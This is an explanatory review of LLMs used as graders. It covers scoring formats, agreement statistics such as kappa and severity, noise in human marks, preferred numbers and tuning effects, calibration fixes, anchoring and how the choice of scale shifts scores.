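# LLM judges as graders: how fine, how strict and how sound their scores are, and where they fail on style

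## LLM judges and how their scores are compared with human ones

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, used to grade work. The work may be a school essay, a law exam or a translation, but in research it is most often the output of another language model. Researchers and makers of educational software use LLM judges for a good deal of grading because human marking is slow and costly, while one model can grade almost any kind of work given written criteria.

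People draw conclusions from small differences in LLM judges' scores. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, gives a typical case in which developers call a method better because its score rose from 7.2 to 7.4 on MT-Bench, a set of test questions whose answers an LLM judge marks. Whether a 0.2-point difference means anything depends on how the judge produces its scores and how closely they match human scores.

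### What the judge receives and returns

The judge works from a prompt, which contains the work and the instructions for grading it. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts a prompt may have: a role for the model, instructions, the criteria with their definitions, reference answers, the work itself and the required output format. The rubric consists of the criteria and a description of each level of performance. The prompt also sets a scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100.

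Some judge prompts give little guidance on scoring. The one in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes the model as an expert evaluator, gives one line each to helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and ends with "Provide only a single integer score from 0 to 100, with no explanation." It doesn't define a 40 or a 70, so the meaning of the scale comes entirely from the model.

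*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM judge to grade German law exams. The judge receives the case, an expert's reference solution and the answer to be graded. It scores the answer on ten dimensions, including the correctness of the result, legal grounding and terminology. The ten scores add up to a raw score out of 100, which a conversion table turns into a German law grade from 0 to 18. The pass mark is 50 raw points.

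An LLM judge usually returns a written comment with its score, but the comment is optional. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) ran 11 models on 20 datasets in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. They mostly used the instructions that human annotators had followed, and added a line telling the models not to explain their answers.

### Direct scores and pairwise comparisons

A direct score is a number that the judge gives to one piece of work on its own. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two pieces together and returns only which is better. Human examiners have the same choice. *multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, a Cambridge study of English essays, compares ordinary marking by one examiner with methods that pool several people's judgments, including pairwise comparison.

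LLM judges separate close cases better when they compare two replies than when they score each one directly. *PersEvalBench* (2026) contains 403 pairs of chatbot replies. In each pair, one reply uses the user's history appropriately and the other does not. When five LLM judges scored every reply from 1 to 5, the appropriate reply got the higher score in 63.0% of pairs and the two tied in 35.9%. When asked which of the two was better, the same judges chose correctly 89.0% of the time. Ties account for much of this gap. The direct scores put the wrong reply ahead in only about 1% of pairs, and breaking ties at random would have raised their accuracy to about 81%.

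Anand analyzed 350,000 judgments from a panel of nine judges, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. When the judges scored answers directly, they disagreed about which systems deserved higher scores, and averaging over more test questions could not remove that disagreement. Pairwise comparisons almost eliminated it but introduced a new bias, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. That is more than the median improvement in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected, so a careful evaluator runs each pair in both orders.

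A pairwise win also doesn't show how much better the winner is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, gave pairs of answers direct scores that differed on average by 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, with no significant difference between the two sides. Both models still picked winners when they had to choose, but on many questions the winner changed from one run to the next. The better of two answers may also still be poor. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) argues that rubric-based grading and educational feedback need calibrated absolute scores. For example, a teacher deciding whether an essay passes needs a score and a way to check that it is right.

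### Two judges and five measures

Suppose people mark five essays 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. Judge A gives them 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7. Judge B gives every essay two points less than the humans did. Both judges put the essays in the same order as the humans did, but their marks would mislead anyone who treated them as equivalent to human marks.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
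| Marks | 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Severity | 0 | 2 |
| Slope | 0.25 | 1 |

**Correlation** measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation uses the marks themselves and equals 1 when one set plotted against the other forms a rising straight line, while Spearman's uses only the rank order. Neither changes if one takes two points off every mark or shrinks their spread to a quarter, which is why A and B both score 1. Meadows and Billington warned in a 2005 review of research on marking that human examiners can also show high consistency while their averages lie far apart.

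In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), an LLM judge counted the errors in summaries of psychiatric records, and a human annotator checked which of the reported errors were real. The judge ranked the summaries much as the annotator did (Spearman 0.77), but it overcounted by an average of 4.3 errors per summary. Lin's concordance coefficient, which falls when two sets of numbers differ in level or spread, was only 0.10.

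**Quadratic weighted kappa** is the usual statistic in essay scoring. The formula in *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) comes down to

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{G_{\text{actual}}}{G_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $G_{\text{actual}}$ is the average squared gap between the human mark and the judge's mark for the same essay, and $G_{\text{chance}}$ is what that average would be if the two sets of marks were unrelated. Because the gaps are squared, a miss of four points counts sixteen times as much as a miss of one. For Judge A, the average squared gap is 4.5. Pairing each of its marks with every human mark gives an average of 8.5, so the result is 1 − 4.5/8.5, or 0.47. For Judge B, the two averages are 4 and 20, which gives 0.80.

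Kappa corrects for chance because a program that gives every essay the most common mark can reach 60% accuracy or more, as *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) points out. Such a program has a kappa of 0. But the correction also makes kappa depend on how the marks are distributed. If the human marks ran only from 5 to 7 in half-point steps, Judge B's two-point shortfall would give a kappa of 0.20 instead of 0.80. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) therefore also reports a simpler figure, the share of marks that fall within one point of each other.

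The verbal labels for kappa can also mislead. Under the convention that *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) follows, 0.80 counts as "almost perfect", yet Judge B reaches it while marking every essay two points low. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit of 12 LLM judges on student essays, Sunkavalli (2026) notes that severity lowers kappa but cannot be identified from kappa alone. A middling value may come from severity, compression (a range of marks narrower than the human one) or scatter.

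**Mean absolute error** is the average size of the gap between the judge's mark and the human's. It is measured in marks, so a teacher can easily tell whether it matters. It does not show whether the judge marks too high or too low, and it can be small even when the judge gives every essay a similar mark. If the human marks were 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7, a judge that gave every essay a 6 would have an error of only 0.4, though its marks would not distinguish between the essays at all.

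**Severity** is the average human mark minus the average judge mark, so a lenient judge has a negative value. Large errors in opposite directions cancel. Judge A, for example, has a severity of exactly 0 although it overrates the weakest essay by three points and underrates the strongest by three. Nagl and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a mean absolute error of 10.8 points on a 100-point scale, even though its average mark was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average.

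**Slope** is how much the judge's mark rises, on average, when the human mark rises by one point. It shows the problem with Judge A but not the one with Judge B. A slope below 1 is a sign of compression, but it can also result from weak correlation, because the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the judge's spread to the human spread. A judge whose marks were as spread out as the human marks, but correlated with them at only 0.5, would also have a slope of 0.5. A check for compression should therefore look at the spread of the marks as well.

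### Two meanings of "conservative"

People often call LLM judges conservative, meaning either that they mark low or that they avoid extreme scores. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, uses the word in the first sense. Its panel of three judges scored 0.21 points below the human annotators on a five-point scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reports evidence from earlier studies that fits the second sense, with LLM judges crowding their scores toward the centre of the scale.

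A judge's scores can be both compressed and strict, as when it gives our five essays 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. They can also be compressed but lenient, as with marks of 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5 and 9.

A judge that uses too narrow a range of scores can seem harsh if it is tested only on strong work, or generous if it is tested only on weak work. Humans gave the two best essays 8 and 10, while Judge A gave them 6.5 and 7, so on those essays alone it looks too severe by an average of 2.25 points. On the two worst essays, it looks too lenient by the same amount. Judge B is two points low on both pairs.

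Adding two points to every mark corrects Judge B's scores. Judge A's scores need to be stretched about their middle, because adding a constant would leave them just as close together. But even stretching can't separate essays that the judge has given the same mark. If Judge A could give only whole numbers, its marks might be 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7. Their correlation with the human marks would still be 0.89, but the essays that people marked 4, 6 and 8 would all have a 6.

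### The human mark as a noisy reference

All five measures treat the human mark as the right answer, but researchers in educational measurement, the field that studies exams and examiners, have long known that human marks can be wrong. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) catalogues some seventy-five years of findings on how human raters distort marks, and Eckes (2017) defines the main distortions in *Rater effects*. Severity means the same for a person as for an LLM judge, and Eckes says most researchers consider it the most pervasive and harmful effect. Central tendency is a preference for marks near the midpoint of the scale; when marks bunch around some other point, the general name is restriction of range. Halo means that a rater gives similar marks on criteria that ought to be distinct, for instance because a good general impression of an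 essay raises its marks for grammar, argument and structure.

These effects can be large. Nagl and colleagues cite a German study in which 23 graders each marked 15 beginners' law exams. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale of 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, used 16.4 million marking records from England's 2017 exams to estimate how likely a candidate was to receive the "definitive" grade, the one senior examiners' marks would give. The probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for an English language and literature qualification. Some of the shortfall in English may not be error, because an essay can have more than one legitimate mark and the exam boards' systems record only one.

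Training brings human raters' average scores close together. On the English essays in Sunkavalli's audit, the two trained raters of each set differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range. They still disagreed about individual essays, and this disagreement limits how closely any judge can match human scores. Bavaresco and colleagues estimated that limit by comparing single human raters with the pooled human marks. On one set of Chinese–English translations, GPT-4o, now an old model, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.54, not far below the roughly 0.62 that a single person reached.

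A judge's errors are therefore best compared with those of a human colleague. In Nagl and colleagues' study, three people marked each law solution without seeing one another's marks, and their highest and lowest marks differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100. That figure is not directly comparable with the judge's error of 10.8, because the range of three marks is wider than the gap between one mark and an average. Nagl and colleagues make a direct comparison with a test from earlier work, which measures the share of human reviewers whom the judge matches or beats as a stand-in. On solutions written by people, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched or beat three of the five reviewers, which is enough to pass, but five reviewers are too few for a firm conclusion. On solutions written by LLMs, GPT-5.4-mini matched none.

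Noise in the human marks also distorts the slope. In the classical theory that Meadows and Billington set out, each mark is a true score plus an error, and a test's reliability is the share of the variation in marks that comes from the true scores. If human marks have a reliability of 0.8, a judge that returned every true score would have a slope of 0.8 against them, and would seem to compress the range of marks. This is regression to the mean, and it happens because essays with very high marks have, on average, been marked above their true scores. Sunkavalli avoids this by sorting essays by one rater's marks and then comparing the judge with a second rater, whose errors are independent of the first's.

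None of these methods helps when people and models make the same mistake. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that the two may agree only because similar biases affect both. If an examiner and an LLM judge both overrate an essay because it is long, every measure in the table above will count their agreement as accuracy.

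## Why certain numbers come up again and again

Some numbers turn up in an LLM judge's scores far more often than the quality of the work can explain. A number that a model gives unusually often, whatever it is grading, is called a preferred number. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked several models to rate the negativity of American campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, and Llama-3.3-70B gave most of them a 1 or an 8. Preferred numbers differ between models. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 judges scored most solutions to hard mathematics problems close to 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale for the same solutions.

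### From a text to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or short numbers. It passes the prompt, including the text to grade, through a stack of layers, each of which does further calculations on the results of the one before. The last layer gives every token in the model's vocabulary a number called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

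$$P(y) = \frac{e^{\,l(y)/T}}{\sum_k e^{\,l(k)/T}}$$

Here $l(y)$ is the logit of token $y$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user can often set. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. On a scale from 1 to 9, each score is usually a single token, so nine of these probabilities describe how the judge rates the text. The software then outputs either the most likely score or one drawn at random according to the probabilities.

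In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced how five open models turn what they read into a score. They found that 1-to-5 ratings and yes-or-no verdicts rely on many of the same components in the middle and late layers, and that separate components near the end convert the shared signal into the required format. To test this, they recorded the shared components' activity during a prompt that led to a top rating and copied it into a prompt that would have led to "no". In Qwen2.5-7B, the verdict switched to the positive answer in at least 99% of cases on three tasks. The other four models switched in fewer than 5% of cases on one of those tasks, which required choosing between three labels. Feldhus and colleagues attribute such failures to the final conversion step, and conclude that a model's internal judgment can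 be better than the score it outputs.

That may not hold when a judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric, which is the kind of grading that matters most here. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained small classifiers to predict human judgments from the internal activity of open models. The classifiers predicted those judgments better than the printed verdict did when the judges compared two answers, but they had no advantage on two tasks with single-answer rubric scoring. In those two tasks, the decision formed only in about the last tenth of the model's layers.

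### Two texts with the same score

Even without looking inside the model, one can often see a difference that the printed score hides. Suppose a judge gives two texts these probabilities:

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 6 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Probability of 7 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Probability of 8 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Probability of 9 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Likeliest number | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 7.52 | 8.13 |

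If the software prints the most likely score, both texts get an 8. If it averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, B comes out 0.61 points ahead. Randomly drawn scores can replace this average only if there are many draws. With one draw per text, B scores higher 55% of the time, the two tie 29% of the time, and A scores higher 16% of the time.

The example also shows that even a mild general preference for 8 can produce many 8s. Moving just 0.03 of A's probability from 8 to 7 would change its score to 7, and moving 0.06 of B's from 8 to 9 would change its score to 9.

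LLM judges often give two answers the same score. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score pairs of answers from 1 to 9, with one answer in each pair known to be better. When the score was the model's most likely number, GPT-4o tied 17% of the pairs and Llama-3.1-8B tied 35%. In about 70% of those ties, the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, was higher for the better answer.

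The average can only recover a difference if the judge spreads its probability over several numbers. Licht and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B put much more of its probability on its most likely number than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did, so averaging smoothed its scores less. Asking for an explanation before the score also concentrates the probability. On Wang and colleagues' nine-point scale, it cut the typical spread of GPT-4o's probabilities from about 0.8 points to 0.3, because the explanation had largely determined the score before the model gave the number.

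### Preferred numbers with nothing to grade

A request for a random number shows a model's bias toward certain numbers most plainly, because every answer in the range is equally good. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 10 answered 7 in 97% of cases. When the range was 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of cases. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of cases.

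Models may favour certain numbers because those numbers are common in their training text. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, suggest this explanation for 42. Licht and colleagues report that "25 percent" appears about five million times in one large training collection, compared with about one million for "24 percent" or "26 percent".

A model's preference for certain numbers may also come from the later stages of its training. Learning from a huge body of text first produces a base model, which can continue a passage but often fails to follow instructions. Developers then train it on requests paired with good replies (instruction tuning) and usually also train it towards the kinds of reply that people like better (preference tuning). *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found that tuned versions of Llama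 3.1 strongly favoured 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 10, while the base models were much closer to an even spread.

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) tested this more thoroughly by calculating the probability of every number instead of counting answers. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned version spread probability less evenly across the numbers. When the tuned Gemma 3 4B was asked for a number from 1 to 30 and made to begin its reply with "Answer:", it gave 17 a probability that rounds to 1.000. But the tuned models did not converge on one number. For ranges beyond 10, no number was the top choice in more than 42% of the tuned cases, and 17 became more likely in ten pairs and less likely in five.

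A very small part of a model can control such a preference. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B for numbers from 1 to 40. When they switched off one of the model's internal units, the share of 17s rose from 2% to 77%. Huang and Liu do not establish how training produces the preference.

Models may not favour the same numbers when grading as when picking at random. Ansari found that tuned models almost never pick multiples of 10 when asked for a random number up to 100, but Licht and colleagues note that models often choose multiples of 5 or 10 when grading texts on a scale from 0 to 100. Testing whether tuning causes preferred numbers in grading therefore requires comparing grades rather than random numbers.

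### Grades before and after tuning

Sato, Kim and colleagues made that comparison in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (January 2026), using the base and tuned versions of four open models: Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The models graded translations in seven language pairs, corrections of ungrammatical sentences in three datasets, and the difficulty of words in nine languages, always on a scale from 0 to 9. For each item, the researchers drew ten scores at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged them.

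The base models' scores varied widely. The tuned models' scores clustered around 8 and were distributed similarly across most language pairs, whether or not the human scores were. The exceptions were translations from Nepali and Sinhala, where no single score dominated. Sato and colleagues suggest this is because these languages are rarer in the tuning data.

They measured the crowding with kurtosis, which is high when most values sit close together and a few lie far away by comparison:

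$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{s}\right)^4 - 3$$

In this formula, $\bar{x}$ is the average score and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. If 90 of 100 essays get an 8, five get a 7 and five get a 9, the kurtosis is 7. If 98 get an 8, one gets a 7 and one gets a 9, the kurtosis is 47.

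The change was largest for translations from English to German, where the human scores had a kurtosis of 1.48:

| Model | Kurtosis, base | Kurtosis, tuned | Correlation with human scores, base | Correlation with human scores, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.53 | 4.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

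(One table in the paper gives the tuned Qwen2 a kurtosis of 21.05, the same as Llama's, but two others give 4.21.)

Kurtosis rose after tuning in all 12 combinations of model and dataset for grammar and in 30 of 36 for word difficulty, but in only 15 of 28 for translation. In translation, it rose for every language pair with Gemma but for only one with Qwen2. So tuning can make a judge's scores crowd together, but how much depends on the model and the task.

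Kurtosis also fails to detect some kinds of crowding. If a judge gave half of all essays a 7 and the other half an 8, the scores would have a kurtosis of −2, the lowest value possible. Two separate clusters of scores, like the 1s and 8s that Llama-3.3-70B gave the campaign advertisements, can therefore look like an even spread.

Sato and colleagues measured a judge's accuracy by how well its scores correlated with human scores. Across models and datasets, judges whose scores had higher kurtosis were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.60 between kurtosis and accuracy for both translation and grammar. The researchers conclude that one can use kurtosis to choose between judges when there are no human scores. But the correlation doesn't show that crowding causes the errors. When most translations are about equally good, a judge's scores should crowd together, and the small differences that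 remain are harder for any judge to match. The human scores for the English–German translations, for example, were the most crowded of the seven language pairs.

Despite the crowding, the tuned models usually graded better than the base models. Their scores correlated more closely with the human scores in 24 of the 28 translation cases and 8 of the 12 grammar cases. All four exceptions in translation were Gemma, the model whose scores were most crowded. The tuned models probably did better because base models are poor at following instructions, so much of the variety in their scores is random. The base version of Mistral's scores for English–Chinese translations were widely spread, but their correlation with the human scores was only 0.04. After tuning, the scores were far more crowded, but the correlation rose to 0.22.

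All four models are old and small, released in 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). The figures are therefore weak evidence of how strongly a current judge favours particular numbers. They also can't show which part of tuning is responsible, because the companies did not publish all their tuning data and methods.

### What temperature and recalibration did

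Sato and colleagues then tried to spread out the tuned models' scores on the English–German translations and a set of English grammar corrections, first by varying the temperature from 0.4 to 1.3. Higher temperatures lowered the kurtosis, especially for the models with the most crowded scores. But the translation scores matched the human ones best at 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the other three models, both close to the usual settings.

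More varied scores are not necessarily better grades. In the four-number example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 flattens the probabilities for both texts, but 8 stays the most likely number for each because temperature never changes the order of the probabilities. The average scores become 7.51 and 7.94, so the gap between the texts shrinks from 0.61 to 0.43. Individual sampled scores vary more, but the extra variation is unrelated to the texts' quality.

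The other method was recalibration, which gives a score less weight if the judge gives it more often than people do. Sato and colleagues estimated how often each model gave each score overall, and used human-marked translations or corrections to estimate how often people did. They then recomputed each item's average from its ten scores, weighting each score by the human frequency divided by the model's.

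On the translations, recalibration lowered the kurtosis of all four models but hardly helped their accuracy. Llama's correlation with the human scores rose from 0.35 to 0.38 and Mistral's fell from 0.20 to 0.15, while the other two models' correlations barely changed. On the grammar corrections, Mistral's correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.30, but Llama's fell from 0.18 to 0.02. The method is limited because an item that got an 8 in all ten draws still averages 8, whatever weight the method gives an 8.

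Sato and colleagues had more success with a different scale. But changing the scale can itself raise or lower scores, as *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) found with GPT-5-mini.

### Correcting for a model's favourite random numbers

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, published a correction in August 2026 that measures the preference separately from the grading. They asked each judge for a random number on the grading scale, in ten different wordings, and averaged the probabilities. In one version of the method, the grading instructions came before the request. They then adjusted the judge's probabilities when it graded real work:

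$$\tilde{P}(y) \propto P(y)\left(\frac{1/n}{P_{\text{random}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Here $n$ is the number of possible scores, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Asato and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using human-marked examples. The final score was the average under the adjusted probabilities.

Suppose the judge in the four-number example is asked for a random number from 6 to 9, and gives 8 a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2. With $\lambda$ equal to 1, the correction halves the weight of 8 relative to the others, so the most likely score becomes 7 for text A and 9 for text B.

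Asato and colleagues tested the method on five small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Prometheus-7B-v2.0, a model built for grading. The judges rated the helpfulness of chatbot replies, the coherence of summaries, and how similar or closely related two sentences were. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with human scores. The last column shows results for an older method, contextual calibration, which measures the preference by having the judge grade an empty input such as "N/A".

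| Task | No correction | Random numbers | Random numbers after grading instructions | Empty input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.156 |
| Summary coherence | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.380 | 0.368 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
| Sentence relatedness | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.617 | 0.628 |

The correction helped on average, but the gains were modest and uneven. The largest gain, on sentence similarity, came mostly from Llama, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The average of the other four models rose from 0.75 to 0.78. On relatedness, only Llama and Gemma changed by more than 0.002. The older method did better on two of the four tasks.

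The version with grading instructions usually worked better, which fits the evidence that preferences depend on the instructions in the prompt. Without the instructions, Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest numbers, Gemma favoured both ends of the scale, and Qwen and Mistral often favoured 1. Adding the instructions changed these patterns considerably.

The two kinds of preference differed on the helpfulness task. People gave the top score of 4 more often than any other, but every model except Prometheus gave most replies a 3. These models rarely chose 3 as a random number, so the correction, which raises the probability of rarely chosen numbers, made 3 even more likely. In the four-number example, if the judge gave 8 a probability of only 0.1 as a random number and each of the others 0.3, the full correction would make 8 more likely for both texts, raising its probability from 0.42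 to 0.68 for text A and from 0.45 to 0.71 for text B.

### Earlier scores in the prompt

A number already in the prompt can also move a score. Psychologists call the human version anchoring. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop on a number, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw it stop at 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%.

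LLM judges often receive earlier scores, for instance when a program has a text graded, revised and graded again. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how these scores affect grading in August 2026, using eight judges and 20 texts of moderate to good quality on a scale from 0 to 5. Each judge graded the same texts with no history, with a note that the text was a revision, and with that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, unrelated to the text.

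When the prompt included the full history, the average score fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1, 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.25 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B. The average changed by less than 0.1 for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, and showed no clear change for Llama-3.1-8B. With a pass mark of 4, the pass rate fell by 22 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 with GPT-4.1.

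For one piece of creative writing, Kapetanovic and colleagues also recorded the probabilities that GPT-4.1 gave to the first digit of its score (scores could have decimals, such as 4.5). Without an earlier score in the prompt, the probability was 0.93 for a 5 and 0.07 for a 4. Adding an earlier score raised the probability of a 4 to almost exactly 1. This happened whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, although the word "anchoring" suggests that a lower earlier score would pull the new one further down. When GPT-4.1 graded a summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27.

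The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number itself. In the creative-writing case, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with only the note about a revision, and 4.36 with the full history. The full history added the attempt number as well as the earlier score, and no version of the prompt included an irrelevant number for comparison. Because every earlier score was below 4, the study also can't show whether a high one would pull scores up. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that even a score for a different text can have an influence, since judges' scores shift with the mark attached to a reference answer in the prompt.

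Warning the judge helped on one task but not on another. On the summary, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, by 0.46 when the prompt told it to disregard earlier scores, and by 0.63 when the prompt asked it to analyse each criterion before scoring. In the other task, GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories with a wrong earlier label in view. The label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68% under the ordinary prompt, but with the warning its accuracy was 74% whether or not the label was present. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend keeping earlier scores out of the prompt where possible.

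## How the choice of scale changes the score

An LLM judge that tends to give certain numbers can't make full use of a fine scale. A 100-point scale gives somewhat finer scores than a 5-point one, but nowhere near twenty times finer. Changing the scale can also raise or lower the scores.

### Values offered, used and informative

In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges score 15,406 chatbot replies to 4,000 prompts, once from 1 to 5 and once from 0 to 100. The larger scale has 101 values, but each judge used only 33 to 37 of them, mostly multiples of five. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 99.6% of the scores were multiples of five, and four numbers (85, 75, 65 and 45) made up 70%. With such a judge, raising the pass mark from 71 to 75 changes almost nothing, but raising it from 75 to 76 fails every reply that scored 75.

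Even the number of values used overstates how fine the scores are, because a value that the judge gave once counts as much as one it gave thousands of times. Gondara and colleagues therefore calculate an effective number of levels:

$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of replies that got score $i$, and the sum is the chance that two randomly chosen replies have the same score. A judge that spreads its scores evenly over five values has five effective levels. A judge that gives half of the replies an 85 and splits the rest evenly among five other scores uses six values but has only 3.3 effective levels.

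| Judge | Effective levels, 1–5 | Effective levels, 0–100 | Top choice matches GPT-4's, 1–5 | Top choice matches GPT-4's, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.2 | 7.0 | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.3 | 9.9 | 57.2% | 61.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 3.8 | 8.2 | 48.3% | 53.7% |

The 0–100 scale had 1.7 to 3 times as many effective levels as the 1–5 scale. Some of the extra differences were informative, because on the 0–100 scale the reply that the judge scored highest for a prompt was more often one that GPT-4 had also scored highest. Choosing at random would match GPT-4 35.7% of the time. But GPT-4 is also an LLM, so some of this agreement may come from shared biases. Nemotron gave the most scores that were not multiples of five, about a quarter of its total, but agreed least with GPT-4, so such scores are no sign of careful grading.

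These judges always returned their most likely score. Averaging the possible scores by their probabilities would give the 1–5 scale intermediate values too.

A finer scale also gives judges more room to disagree. In *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots use long-term memories, three judge models gave exactly the same score in 40.0% of cases on a 5-point rubric and 13.3% on a 10-point one. Exact matches are less likely on a longer scale even when opinions stay the same, so this comparison overstates the added disagreement. With neighbouring scores grouped together, agreement was 70.0% on the 5-point rubric and 63.3% on the 10-point one. Judging by the percentages, the sample was probably only about 30 cases.

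### Thirteen scales for the same answers

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when only the scale changes. They had GPT-5-mini answer questions from eight benchmarks and then grade its own answers on 13 scales. In the grading prompt, they asked about correctness, completeness and quality and requested a single number between a stated minimum and maximum, without describing what each score meant. Some scales were common, such as 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and others were deliberately odd, such as −5 to 2 and 0.74 to 1.48.

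To compare them, the researchers converted every score to a position between 0 and 100:

$$\text{normalized score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

Kim and colleagues converted all scores to a 0–100 scale, so a 4 on the 0–5 scale became 80. They then compared each answer's score on a different scale with its score on the 0–5 scale. On the four benchmarks with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and programming, an average of 11.8% of scores moved by more than 10 points, and 3.6% moved by more than 20. On the four benchmarks they class as needing more judgment, 19.9% moved by more than 10 points and 7.9% by more than 20.

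The unusual scales raise these averages. But even switching from 0–5 to 0–100, a change a developer might well make, moved 6.9% of scores on the checkable tasks and 15.5% on the others by more than 10 normalized points. Rounding can't explain that, because rounding to the nearest whole number out of 5 moves a score by at most 10 points. Some of the movement may be ordinary variation between runs, since the study doesn't compare repeated grading on the same scale.

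The need for judgment doesn't fully explain the difference between the two groups of tasks. IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit, had the highest average rate, at 26.0%. Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, had a rate of 9.9%, lower than three of the four checkable benchmarks. This may be because nearly all its answers scored close to the maximum, with an average of 97.4 on the 0–5 scale. The other two benchmarks in Arena-Hard's group, which cover writing tasks and real user requests, had rates of 20.7% and 23.1%.

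The scale also changed how strict the judge was. The writing answers averaged 89.9 on the 0–5 scale, 85.9 on 0–100, 84.5 on 0–10 and 79.9 on 0.74–1.48. A judge's strictness therefore depends partly on the scale, and a measurement of it on one scale may not hold on another.

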